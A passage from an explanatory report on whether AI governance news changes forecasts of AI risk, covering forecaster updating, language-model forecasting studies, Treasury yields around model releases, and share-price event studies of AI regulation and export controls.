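The experts in *Conditional Trees* likewise expected to learn more from later events. Based on their answers, questions about 2030 averaged 0.63% of the maximum score, compared with 5.9% for questions about 2050 to 2070. Most governance news is about the next few years, so it would tend to be less informative by this measure.

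Something close to governance news did change a few forecasts during the collaboration, though. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to policymakers' and the public's attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. They already believed that AI was dangerous, so they could learn little about the danger from officials' concern, but they could learn that society might respond. The same concern might give a sceptic evidence of danger, and so a reason to raise their estimate.

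Both groups also said that whether their peers changed their minds by 2030 would be highly informative. The institute thinks this is mostly because a change of mind by someone you trust suggests new evidence. That reasoning holds only if the person you trust knows something you don't.

Seven of the superforecasters in *Conditional Trees* estimated the risk of extinction in July 2023 and again in early 2024, before and after Biden's executive order and the British summit. Five gave the same estimate both times, while one went from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. No one's estimate fell, so there is no sign that the governance news reassured them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two who raised their estimates may have been reacting to events or to the exercise itself, which made them think through sixteen scenarios.

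### Checking the named events against a market

To test whether events named in advance matter, someone has to wait for them and then check whether the forecasts changed. Dai and colleagues did this with language models and 293 Polymarket questions. They gave each model recent news articles and asked it to name an event that would be settled within a set 30-day period and would affect the answer to the question. Another model determined when the event was settled. The researchers then compared the average market price in the 24 hours before that time with the average in the 24 hours after it.

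Price changes at the times picked by the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 0.016 bits, equivalent to a market moving from 50% to about 57%. Times picked at random averaged 0.007 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to about 55%. The largest price change in each period averaged 0.129 bits, equivalent to a move from 50% to 71%, but nobody could know beforehand when it would come. Only three of the eight models did significantly better than random timing.

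Part of the difficulty is choosing which step in a process to watch. After thieves stole jewels from the Louvre, Polymarket traders bet on whether any of the jewels would be returned by the end of the year. One model proposed watching for a suspect to be identified or arrested, and another proposed watching for a suspect to be both arrested and charged. When police arrested two suspects, the price change scored 0.135 bits. When the charges came four days later, the price change scored 0.002 bits, because traders had largely priced them in.

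A forecaster may revise her forecast at each step as a bill becomes more likely to pass. If she named the signing of a national licensing law as the decisive event, a researcher who checks her forecast on the day of the signing may find almost no change and wrongly conclude that she didn't mean what she said.

Many of the highest-scoring events that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 proposed were public announcements, not concrete actions or institutional commitments. Market prices moved around the time of these announcements. But when Dai and colleagues told other models how GPT-5.4's events had turned out, those models' forecasts improved only slightly on one measure of accuracy and not at all on another. Events from the two best models helped more on both measures. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from one comparison and the researchers identified the pattern by reading examples. It does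 fit with the doubt about voluntary pledges, since the market may move on the day of a pledge even if the pledge is weak evidence of what the company will do.

The price changes also reflect everything else that happened in those two days. Polymarket questions usually resolve within months, so an event that moves the price of one might have no bearing on the risk of extinction by 2100.

### Weak signals, strong signals and small steps

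In a laboratory test of updating, the experimenter decides how informative each signal is. For example, people might see coloured balls drawn from one of two urns and estimate the probability that they came from each urn. They know how many balls of each colour each urn contains, so Bayes' rule gives a single correct answer.

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler tested their finding about weak and strong evidence, discussed earlier, in experiments and with data from sports betting and financial markets. Their explanation is that people know which way to revise but are unsure how far. If so, people will tend to make moderate revisions even when the evidence calls for tiny or huge ones.

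Much governance news is probably weak evidence about AI. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk at 5% and reads ten unrelated announcements, each of which slightly favours a higher risk, with a Bayes factor of 1.05. Together they should raise her estimate to 7.9%. If she overreacts slightly to each and uses a factor of 1.1, she ends up at 12%. If the ten announcements are all reports of the same event, her estimate should rise only to about 5.2%.

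She may make the opposite mistake and revise too little when the evidence is strong. Suppose a government stops all large training runs and publishes convincing test results that are 20 times as likely if AI is about to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't. Her probability of catastrophe should rise from 5% to 51%. If she treats the results as only 5 times as likely because she is used to small revisions, it will rise to only 21%.

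Nobody knows the correct factor for real governance news, and the experiments can't provide it. They are still a reason to write down an estimate of the factor before changing the forecast.

Research on real forecasters gives more support to small revisions. In *Small Steps to Accuracy*, Atanasov and colleagues analysed more than 400,000 predictions on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small updates. Less skilled forecasters tended to confirm their initial judgement or make rare, large revisions.

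This needn't conflict with the laboratory results. Someone who follows a subject closely sees many weak pieces of evidence and can adjust a little for each, while someone who returns after six months has to catch up all at once. Small steps may also reflect a good initial forecast, which leaves less to correct. Copying the habit without doing the reading won't make anyone more accurate, and revising after every headline about AI policy could just add noise.

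Geopolitical tournaments also give forecasters the regular feedback that long-range questions lack. McCaslin and colleagues cite one competition in which the average question was open for 214 days. The finding about small steps therefore applies best to short-term AI questions, such as whether a bill will pass by March. We don't know whether people who update well on those questions also update well on distant risks.

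### Language models reading the news

*Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2026) compares language models' revisions with those of the Metaculus crowd. The researchers treated each new comment on a question as a sign that something might have happened, searched for articles from the week before, and kept the one most similar to the comment. This gave them 1,613 question-article pairs covering 203 questions. For each pair, each model forecast the question without the article and then with it.

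The researchers classified every change as up, down or unchanged. The best model agreed with the crowd 35% of the time, barely above the 33% expected from random guessing. Asking the models directly which way the news should move the forecast, if at all, worked better. One model's agreement rose from 34% to nearly 49%. Anyone using a small model to sort policy news might therefore do better to ask for a direction than for a new probability.

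Giving the models all the earlier articles as well didn't help, and the best model's agreement fell from 35% to 32%. Showing them the crowd's forecast didn't help either. The models often changed their forecasts when the crowd didn't, and they confused upward and downward moves, so Yuan and colleagues' description of them as generally too conservative only partly fits the results.

The test also has limits that make the models look worse, or at least harder to judge. The models gave their probabilities on a scale from 1 to 10, which is too coarse to show a revision of three percentage points. The researchers put the crowd's probabilities through a formula that turns a rise from 55% to 70% into one from about 53% to 62%, so the sizes of the revisions are hard to compare. The models also had at most 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models.

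The researchers scored models on agreement with the crowd because scoring them on the final outcome would reward a model for guessing 100% on thin evidence. But the crowd can be wrong. If its median doesn't move after an important law because many of its forecasts are stale, a model that revised correctly would lose marks.

Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, tested whether models can name in advance the facts on which their forecasts depend. They had a model forecast the same event many times, and its answers varied. They then looked for factual questions, which they call cruxes, that two forecasts answered differently and that could have changed the conclusion. They also asked models to predict the cruxes before seeing any of the forecasts.

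The events were 59 college basketball games and 15 Metaculus questions. For each one, the researchers mixed up to 25 predicted cruxes with up to 25 real ones and grouped those that amounted to the same question. In the basketball games, 13% of the groups contained both kinds, compared with the 39% expected if the "predicted" and "real" labels were shuffled at random. On the Metaculus questions, the figures were 40% and 71%. The predicted cruxes therefore overlapped with the real ones less than chance would produce, because the two lists were about systematically different things.

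For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, for instance, the predicted cruxes included whether free throws would be decisive, but the forecasts actually differed on facts such as whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. Vagueness explains only part of the mismatch. When the researchers asked for more specific cruxes, the shortfall from chance shrank from about 25 to 16 percentage points.

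None of the forecasts in this test changed in response to news, which matters for governance. If all of a model's forecasts assume that Congress won't pass a licensing law, the law isn't a crux by this definition because the forecasts don't disagree about it, but its passage could still change all of them. A model that lists the law as a crux in advance would be wrong about what divides its forecasts but might be right about what would change them. Reber and colleagues also count every crux equally, regardless of how much it would change the probability.

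People may have similar trouble identifying what their forecasts depend on. A test of language models can't establish that, but it is a reason to compare forecasters' explanations with what they later do.

### Comparing a stated update with a real one

The most direct test would be to ask people for conditional forecasts, wait until the event happens, and ask the same people again. McCaslin and colleagues propose doing this with their own participants, but most of their questions don't resolve until 2030 or later. They also point out that there is little evidence on whether conditional forecasts are accurate, or whether people can forecast more than about five years ahead.

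Surveying forecasters before and after a vote on a bill would give a quicker answer. The organisers would need to ask about the version legislators vote on, because a late amendment could make the earlier answers irrelevant.

This would take a fairly large panel. Suppose a surprising law should lower the average forecast from 4.7% to 4.0%, and each person's answer in each survey has an independent random error of two percentage points. The organisers would need about 130 people to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. LEAP has enough panelists, but other news between the surveys could also change their estimates. The organisers could reduce that problem by running the second survey within days of the vote and asking panelists what else had influenced them.

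## Bond yields around AI model releases

The most complete event study linking AI news, crowd forecasts and market prices covers new AI models, not laws or pledges, so it doesn't measure how investors or forecasters react to governance. Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bond yields around 30 model release dates, using Metaculus to judge whether each release was good or bad news about the pace of AI. Their work shows how much data such a study needs and how hard the results can be to interpret.

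### Why AI should affect interest rates

A bond's yield is the annual return a buyer earns by holding it until the borrower repays. When a bond's price rises, its yield falls. The US Treasury sells ordinary bonds, which pay a fixed number of dollars, and inflation-protected bonds called TIPS. TIPS yields are a fairly direct measure of real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates would rise if investors expected transformative AI, whether it makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer later, or dead. When they save less, there is less money to lend, so borrowers have to pay more for it.

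A simplified version of the formula in Andrews and Farboodi's appendix shows why the two beliefs are hard to tell apart:

> real interest rate ≈ impatience + annual chance of an extreme outcome + γ × expected growth − allowance for uncertainty

An extreme outcome here is one after which money no longer matters, either because everyone is dead or because everyone has all they want. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to people as they get richer. If γ is 2, as Andrews and Farboodi assume, the interest rate rises by two percentage points when expected annual growth rises by one point, or when the annual chance of extinction rises by two. Greater uncertainty about future income lowers the interest rate because it makes people save more. You therefore can't tell from a change in yields alone which belief changed, and yields may not move at all if investors become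 both more hopeful about growth and less afraid of extinction.

Chow and colleagues support the growth part of the argument with data on inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. When real rates were higher, economic growth tended to be faster over the next 10 to 20 years, though these periods overlap, so the data contain few independent observations. The researchers also found this link in tests with growth forecasts, and with inflation forecasts from 89 countries. The link applies to long-term rates, since high interest rates can slow the economy over a year or two.

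In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it.

The theory's obvious weak point, which Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises, is that economic growth can take different forms. If growth mostly means more of the same goods, an extra dollar becomes less useful as people get richer. If it means new goods, such as a cure for a currently untreatable disease, people may want to save to afford them. Andrews and Farboodi cite models of this kind in which faster growth leaves real yields flat or lowers them.

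### Yields fell around new models

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, with windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release. On average, yields at some maturities fell by more than 10 basis points (0.1 percentage points). A fall from 4.25% to 4.15%, for example, would raise the price of a ten-year bond that pays everything at the end by about 1%.

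Yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release and were still lower six weeks after it. Leaks may explain the early start. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. But two or three weeks is a long time for traders to anticipate a release, so other news may also have contributed.

Andrews and Farboodi then split the releases by whether the median Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier ("faster") or later ("slower") between 15 trading days before the release and 15 days after it. Yields fell clearly around the 17 faster releases, while the changes around the 13 slower ones were smaller and not statistically significant. So yields fell when forecasters thought AI was speeding up, the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' theory predicts.

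The study uses three statistical tests. The first compares the results with random dates, and the second shifts the yield data in time, as described earlier. The third ranks the releases by how much yields changed and again by how much the Metaculus date moved, then measures how well the two rankings agree. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The *p*-values below account for Andrews and Farboodi having tested many bonds.

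| Releases and test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
|---|---|---|
| All releases, random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All releases, shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster releases, random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster releases, shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower releases, random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Slower releases, shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Agreement of the two rankings | 0.003 | 0.441 |

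The correction doesn't account for testing two windows, so Andrews and Farboodi suggest doubling the smaller *p*-value in each row. With random dates, the *p*-value for all releases then becomes 0.078, which misses the usual 5% threshold, while those for faster releases and for the rankings become 0.014 and 0.006. The evidence is therefore stronger when the test uses the Metaculus forecasts than when it treats all releases alike. The shifted-yield results are weaker partly because that test can't use releases after 7 July 2025, which leaves 22 of the 30 dates.

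### How closely did yields follow Metaculus?

For ordinary ten-year bonds, the correlation between the two rankings is 0.50 in the short window, meaning that yields tended to fall more when the Metaculus date moved further forward. In the long window the correlation is only 0.15, which could easily be due to chance.

The link may have faded after a few weeks, or other news may have obscured it. There is too little data to tell. If the 30 releases were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would run from roughly 0.15 to 0.75 for the short window and from −0.25 to 0.5 for the long one, so they overlap considerably.

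The releases also aren't independent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025 and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Their short windows share 29 of 31 trading days, so both releases get almost the same yield change and almost the same Metaculus revision. The ranking test counts them as two cases of agreement when they are closer to one. There were 16 release dates in 2025, but only about eight windows of 31 trading days fit in the year without overlapping. The *p*-value of 0.003 therefore probably understates the uncertainty.

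Even if the correlation is reliable, bond traders and Metaculus forecasters may both have reacted to the new model, or to something else that happened in the same six weeks, so it wouldn't show that traders follow Metaculus. It would still be some evidence that the forecasters, most of whom have no money at stake, react to things that investors also react to.

Yields fell after good news about AI progress but didn't rise after bad news, which is also odd. Andrews and Farboodi suspect that the "bad" news wasn't bad. On another Metaculus question, whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 faster releases and by 0.5 points around the 13 slower ones. Investors may care more about whether very capable AI arrives at all than about whether it meets one demanding definition, which includes robotics, a few months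 later. But the crowd's probability on the 2040 question has been above 95% since autumn 2023 and can barely rise further, so the evidence for this explanation comes almost entirely from releases in 2022 and 2023.

### Does the result survive other checks?

OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. A banking panic can lower Treasury yields on its own. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields still fell around the faster releases no matter which one, two or three dates they excluded, but the fall was not statistically significant when they excluded certain pairs or trios.

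The fall in yields at longer maturities also remained statistically significant after controlling for surprises in economic data, stock market volatility and the tone of the news. The same was true when the placebo dates came from Federal Reserve meetings, technology conferences, Treasury auctions or the publication of economic statistics. Adding 14 model releases by Meta and DeepSeek produced a similar but less statistically significant pattern.

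The 2025 releases are perhaps the most valuable check. An earlier version of the study, by Andrews and Farboodi, covered only releases from 2023 and 2024 and found that yields fell around them. When they later analysed 2025 separately, yields also fell around that year's nine faster releases. The replication is imperfect because they also changed the method between versions and one year gives imprecise estimates, but a pattern that came purely from searching old data would have been less likely to continue.

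Share prices showed no clear response. The S&P 500 and Nvidia mostly moved as they did around the placebo dates, whether the release was faster or slower. This doesn't necessarily contradict the bond results. Chow and colleagues explain that faster growth raises future profits but may also raise the interest rate investors use to value them, and that a higher chance of extinction makes shares worth less. Share prices also fluctuate so much that a modest effect would be hard to see in 30 events.

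### Open models and the opposite result

Almost all the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning that only the developer has the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Björkegren studied a larger list of 47 releases, made up of 24 closed models and 23 open ones, whose weights anyone could download. Yields fell around the closed releases and rose around the open ones, so the average change across all 47 was roughly zero.

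The table gives his estimates in basis points, from 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after it, with *p*-values in brackets.

| Maturity | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | −9.8 (0.07) | −4.5 (0.50) | 5.3 (0.53) |
| 10 years | −19.5 (below 0.01) | +12.8 (0.07) | 32.3 (below 0.01) |
| 30 years | −17.6 (0.01) | +12.8 (0.06) | 30.4 (below 0.01) |

The difference between open and closed models is the most certain of these results. The rise around open models alone is much less certain, and Björkegren couldn't distinguish it from the ordinary trend in several of his other tests. His simulations also suggest that the *p*-values are slightly too small, since intervals that should contain the true value 95% of the time contained it about 91 or 92% of the time.

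A general reaction to AI progress doesn't easily explain these results, because open and closed models use similar technology and Metaculus forecasts moved similarly around both. Perhaps open models encourage many more companies to invest and borrow, which would raise interest rates. Investors may also expect the profits from open models to go to different people. Or the dates may happen to coincide with other news. OpenAI released an open model on 5 August 2025, two days before GPT-5, so the regression must divide nearly the same yield movement between the two releases.

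Björkegren found no meaningful difference in bond yields between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later. This may not contradict Andrews and Farboodi, because both of his groups included open and closed models. If faster progress lowers yields when the model is closed and raises them when it's open, combining the two would hide the effect. His separate estimates for open and closed models point slightly in that direction, but he calls them extremely imprecise. The link between forecasts and yields may therefore hold only for closed models, if it holds at all.

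### Why would good news lower yields?

Taken literally, the formula implies that the average release led investors to expect less growth or fewer extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that expected annual growth would have had to fall by 0.049 percentage points per release, or the annual chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points. Greater uncertainty seems to have contributed little.

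These numbers become implausible when added up. Over 30 releases, the annual chance of an extreme outcome would have fallen by 2.93 percentage points in total. Since a probability can't go below zero, investors would have had to start with an annual chance of at least 2.93%, or about 45% over 20 years. Few people think bond traders were that worried, or that hopeful, in November 2022. The growth explanation would require expected annual growth to have fallen by 1.47 percentage points during a boom in AI investment.

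The total is also hard to reconcile with the no-drift property. If traders knew that yields usually fall around a new model's release, they could buy bonds beforehand and profit, which would make the fall happen earlier. A run of surprises in one direction is possible, but traders should be less surprised by each one as the run continues.

Andrews and Farboodi can at least rule out that the chance of an extreme outcome explains all of the movement in bond yields. Suppose an ordinary bond would cost $50 and an inflation-protected one $60 if extinction were impossible. A 10% chance that humanity dies out before the bonds pay lowers the prices to $45 and $54, but the ordinary bond still costs five sixths as much as the inflation-protected one. In the data, long-maturity ordinary bonds became more expensive relative to inflation-protected ones, so something else must have changed as well, possibly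 expected inflation.

Several economists have proposed explanations for falling yields in which investors become *more* optimistic about growth. One is that AI makes shareholders richer, while people who rely on wages and safe bonds expect to be worse off and therefore save more. In Caleb Maresca's model of this, summarised in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls almost to zero. Maresca's earlier paper, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), reached the opposite conclusion with a different model. In that model, a household's share of the AI workforce depends on how rich it is when the technology arrives, so households compete for wealth beforehand and push interest rates up. Because reasonable assumptions can produce either result, we can't interpret a fall in yields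 from theory alone.

Ricardo Caballero's explanation also starts with richer shareholders. Wealthy people save a larger share of their money, so gains from AI increase the supply of savings and lower interest rates. Both explanations would be more convincing if share prices had risen around the releases, but the gains may have gone to the owners of private AI companies, which the S&P 500 doesn't include.

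Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that good AI news makes American government debt safer, because faster economic growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of annual productivity growth would lower Treasury yields by about 70 basis points if markets fully accounted for it. They found that the ten-year yield fell by 9 basis points over fifteen days around 17 model releases. By their estimate, investors would have had to raise their growth expectations by only about 0.013 percentage points to cause that fall.

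Andrews and Farboodi point out that the price of insurance against a US government default showed no strong pattern around releases, though it should have if the debt had become safer. This only partly refutes the explanation from Kung and colleagues, who attribute most of the predicted fall in yields to lower expected inflation and a smaller premium for holding long-term bonds, not to a lower chance of outright default. Their explanation also depends on Congress not spending the extra revenue on tax cuts, although it passed such cuts in 2001 and 2003.

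Other work predicts that yields should have risen, because companies that expect AI to be profitable want to borrow and build, which raises demand for credit. Jessica Wachter and Jonathan Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies About the AI Transition*, use a model in which AI raises expected growth to about 7% a year and the safe interest rate by about half a percentage point. Their interest rate estimate covers the whole effect of AI, so yields could still fall around particular releases. For now, the falls suggest that investors take AI seriously enough for it to affect bonds, but don't show whether investors think it will be good or bad for the economy.

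### What a study of governance news would need

A similar study of governance news would need a few dozen governance events, a forecast of each made just before it happened, and forecasts of AI timelines and risk from the same weeks. Researchers can use Metaculus revisions to sort model releases into good and bad news, but not laws, because the delay a law causes moves the median date later while the progress it reveals moves the date earlier.

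Yields have the same problem, and it is worse for laws than for models:

| What investors conclude from a new law | Real yields, according to the simple formula |
|---|---|
| AI will raise growth later than expected | Fall |
| Extinction is less likely | Fall |
| AI is further along than they thought | Rise |
| The future is harder to predict | Fall |

If yields fell after a licensing law passed, opponents could cite the drop as proof that the law had damaged the economy, and supporters as proof that it had made people safer. The third row isn't certain either, since yields actually fell when the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier.

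The effects would probably be small as well. Suppose investors see a 20% chance that AI adds five percentage points to annual growth, starting five years from now. Over the life of a ten-year bond, this raises expected growth by an average of 0.2 × 5 × 5/10 = 0.5 points a year. A licensing law that delays AI by six months lowers that to 0.2 × 5 × 4.5/10 = 0.45 points. With a γ of 2, the ten-year yield should fall by 10 basis points if investors had not expected the law at all, by 7 if they had given it a 30% chance, and by 1 if they had given it a 90% chance.

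Björkegren's estimate for open models at ten years comes from 23 releases and has a standard error of about 7 basis points, judging by its *p*-value. A study of 23 laws with the same precision would have an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of about 20 basis points. To have the same chance of detecting an effect of 7 basis points, a study would need roughly 190 laws, and for 1 basis point it would need more than 9,000. A state transparency law would presumably affect growth much less than this licensing law does.

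The dates of model releases are also easier to study than the dates of laws. Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern in when companies release models, apart from the growing number each year, so random dates are a reasonable comparison. Legislatures meet in sessions and have deadlines, and laws often take effect on 1 January, so a study of laws should take its placebo dates from days when the same legislature passed laws on unrelated subjects. Even a window that starts 30 trading days before a bill is signed would miss much of the debate over it.

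Model releases also make it harder to isolate the effect of policy news on bond yields. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October 2023, and xAI released its first Grok model on 3 November. The EU adopted the AI Act on 21 May 2024, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4o. A researcher who ignored the releases could easily attribute their effect to the policy. Including both kinds of event in one regression, as Björkegren does with open and closed models, would help less when the dates are this close.

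## Share prices and AI regulation

Bond yields depend on the whole economy, while a share price depends mostly on the future profits of one company. Share prices are therefore better for detecting how a law affects particular businesses, but they are a poor guide to AI timelines or risk, because a rule can raise a company's profits while slowing AI down, or make AI much safer while hardly affecting anyone's profits.

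A licensing law can slow AI progress and still raise the largest developer's share price. In an invented example, AI developers together make $20 billion a year in profit, and the largest makes half of it. The law delays new models, which cuts the industry's profits to $18 billion, and the licence costs the largest company $0.5 billion a year. But smaller rivals can't afford a licence, so the largest company's share of the industry's profits rises to 65%. It now makes 0.65 × 18 − 0.5 = $11.2 billion, and its shares should be worth 12% more. Someone using the share price to forecast AI timelines would wrongly conclude that progress was about to speed up.

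To see how a safety law could leave prices almost unchanged, take a company whose profits grow steadily for as long as humanity survives:

> share value ≈ next year's profit / (required return − growth rate + annual chance of extinction)

Suppose the required return is four percentage points above the growth rate and the annual chance of extinction is 0.10%. A law that lowers that chance to 0.09% cuts the risk by a tenth but raises the value of the shares by only 0.24%, less than many shares move on an ordinary day. The formula leaves out harm to other people unless the company expects to pay for it.

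### Europe's AI Act

*Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, studies how share prices reacted when the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Companies with both a deeper presence in the EU and faster hiring of AI staff earned higher returns when the proposal came out. The researchers think investors valued these companies' experience with European regulation, which the paper calls "jurisdictional capital", because it would help the companies handle the new rules.

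Several details support that explanation. The effect was stronger for AI that the proposal classed as high-risk, and for companies that had complied with similar rules before. Company size, foreign exposure and lobbying didn't explain the effect. Companies with a strong EU presence and growing AI staff also later earned a larger share of their revenue in the EU when their competitors were less established there. The revenue result is useful because it doesn't depend on share prices from a single announcement. Comparing more and less exposed companies using such prices often gives false positives.

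The finding is about differences between companies, so it doesn't show whether investors liked the proposal. If the proposal lowered the share prices of well-established companies by 0.5% and those of other companies by 1.5%, the well-established ones would have outperformed by one percentage point even though their shares fell.

It also has little bearing on AGI timelines. The 2021 proposal mostly regulated particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. A company that is good at compliance can gain customers from such a law without any change in when AGI arrives.

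In *Do Investors Trust in AI Investments of European Companies?*, Keil, Martin and Schiereck (2026) tested whether investors reacted differently to companies' AI-related announcements when these referred to European rules such as the AI Act. They found no significant difference across 526 announcements made between 2015 and 2024 by companies in the STOXX Europe 600 share index. The average return over three days was −0.176%, a loss of about €18 million for a company worth €10 billion. Investors reacted less negatively when a company named a specific technology, worked with AI specialists or made its announcement after the release of ChatGPT.

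The announcements were about companies' own AI plans, so the result doesn't show that investors ignored the AI Act. Investors could read about the law elsewhere, and a company that mentioned it may have told them nothing new. The study may also have had little chance of finding an effect. If 50 of the announcements mentioned the rules and three-day returns had a standard deviation of 3% (both guesses), the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.25 percentage points, which is seven times the average reaction.

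### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Laws usually take so long to pass that investors can anticipate them, but Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 with little warning. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian companies more exposed to the technology did about 9% worse during the ban than shares of those less exposed.

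A 9% fall is large for a chatbot that had been public for four months. If a company's shares are worth 20 years of profit, losing one month's profit should lower their value by about 0.4%, so this fall is equivalent to losing almost 22 months' profit. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or that stricter rules would follow, or the estimate may include the effect of unrelated bad news for the same companies.

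Mirova's *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, a summary of the study, reports that buying the most exposed companies and betting against the least exposed ones would have lost about 1.5% over three days and 5.5% over the 20 trading days around the ban. If the ban was a surprise and investors understood it quickly, most of the loss should have come in the first few days. The slower decline could mean that investors gradually became more pessimistic about when access would return, or it could be noise, since the study covers only one ban.

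The ban may also have affected investors directly. Bertomeu and colleagues found that analysts in Italy published forecasts 29% less often than foreign analysts covering the same companies. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened, particularly for companies with few analysts. With less information, investors may have paid less for the shares even if the ban didn't make the companies less productive. The peer-reviewed version of the study, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, focuses on the analysts.

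The share prices of companies that use AI could in principle be better evidence about timelines than those of developers, because a licence that shuts out rival developers doesn't protect the companies that use AI. Suppose investors expect AI to add 20% to a company's profits starting in five years. At a discount rate of 8%, a law that delays this by six months would lower the company's value by about 0.45%, or by about 0.3% if investors had already given the law a 30% chance of passing.

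*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) offers a way to choose such companies. It ranks shares by how strongly they move with an "AI factor", then compares the top and bottom groups around model releases by five leading developers. The results support using the ranking to measure how sensitive companies are to AI progress. Model releases are news about AI capabilities, but researchers could run the same comparison on days when legislators pass AI laws. They would have to separate the effect of slower AI progress from the effect of users' compliance costs.

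### Export controls

US export controls give researchers many more events to work with. The Commerce Department keeps lists of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply with certain technology without a licence, which the department usually refuses. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024) collected the dates on which the department added 732 Chinese organisations to these lists. They then used supply-chain records to find the American companies selling to those organisations.

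Liberty Street Economics (2024), the New York Fed's research blog, reports that the affected suppliers had a cumulative abnormal return of −2.5% over the twenty days after an announcement. This figure excludes the part of each return explained by five common factors, including the overall market and company size. Suppliers lost an average of $857 million each in market value, or $130 billion in total. *Do Targeted Trade Sanctions Against Chinese Technology Companies Affect US Firms?*, a separate event study, found a similar loss of 2.2%. Some of the announcements it covers are of the same kind, so it is only partly independent evidence.

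The suppliers' later performance supports the share-price result. They had lower revenue, lower profits and fewer employees than similar companies in the same industry. They also stopped selling to some Chinese customers that weren't on any list, probably because they feared those customers would pass the technology on. In the three years after the controls, they didn't find replacement customers in the United States or in friendly countries.

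However, the average covers much more than AI. The department added Huawei in 2019 for violating sanctions on Iran, and other organisations for their links to the Chinese military. The Biden administration's broad controls on advanced chips, announced in October 2022, were closer to AI governance news. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia's shares fell 11% between Thursday's close and midday on Monday, while an index of semiconductor companies fell 6% on Friday and another 3% by midday on Monday.

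Those are raw price changes, and the choice of benchmark makes a big difference. The index fell by about 9% over the two trading days, so if Nvidia normally moves one for one with it, Nvidia's abnormal return was only about −2%. But the controls presumably lowered the index too, so subtracting its fall removes part of the effect we want to measure. The raw 11% fall includes that part, but also the effect of any other bad news from those two days.

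Even with a perfect estimate of the suppliers' losses, we wouldn't know how much the controls slowed Chinese AI. Crosignani and colleagues found that the Chinese companies on the lists turned to new domestic suppliers and bought more from foreign ones. Chinese chip makers, for instance, bought more machines from the Dutch company ASML until the Netherlands restricted those sales several years later. An American company loses the same revenue whether its former customer gives up or buys from someone else. The same $130 billion loss to shareholders could therefore accompany a delay of years or almost no delay. Crosignani and colleagues think the recent successes of Huawei and the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek cast doubt on how well the controls preserve the American lead.

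The losses also don't show that American AI will arrive later. The affected suppliers didn't significantly reduce their capital spending, which suggests the controls hadn't changed their long-term investment plans much.

### California's bills

There seems to be no event study of SB 1047, the best-known American AI safety bill to fail. According to Legal Dive, the bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to develop or took large amounts of computing to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on a Sunday in September 2024, so the first share prices to reflect the veto also reflected other news from that weekend.

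By then the bill was already weaker. Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic was heavily involved in amendments under which a company would face punishment only if its model harmed the public. Investors may have reacted more to the amendments than to the veto, though the amendments are harder to date.

The companies with the most at stake, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, had no publicly traded shares. The large listed developers earn most of their money from other products, so such a bill would have little effect on their share prices. Suppose complying with it would cost a company $100 million a year out of profits of $100 billion. The bill would lower the company's value by 0.1%. If investors had thought a veto was 60% likely, the veto should raise the share price by 0.04%. With a standard deviation of 1.5% in daily share returns, a study would need about 11,000 independent vetoes to have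 an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

SB 53, the law California adopted a year later, would be no easier to study, since it mostly requires developers to disclose information. Yet $100 million a year could pay for a lot of safety testing. If that testing caught one dangerous model, the bill would affect risk far more than it affected any share price.

### A news factor that may track regulation

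A different method is to measure news continuously and see which shares move with it. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, applied this method to the *Wall Street Journal*. Out of 387,051 articles from 2016 to 2025, Shen kept the 7,787 that contained at least one AI term and at least one word related to risk.

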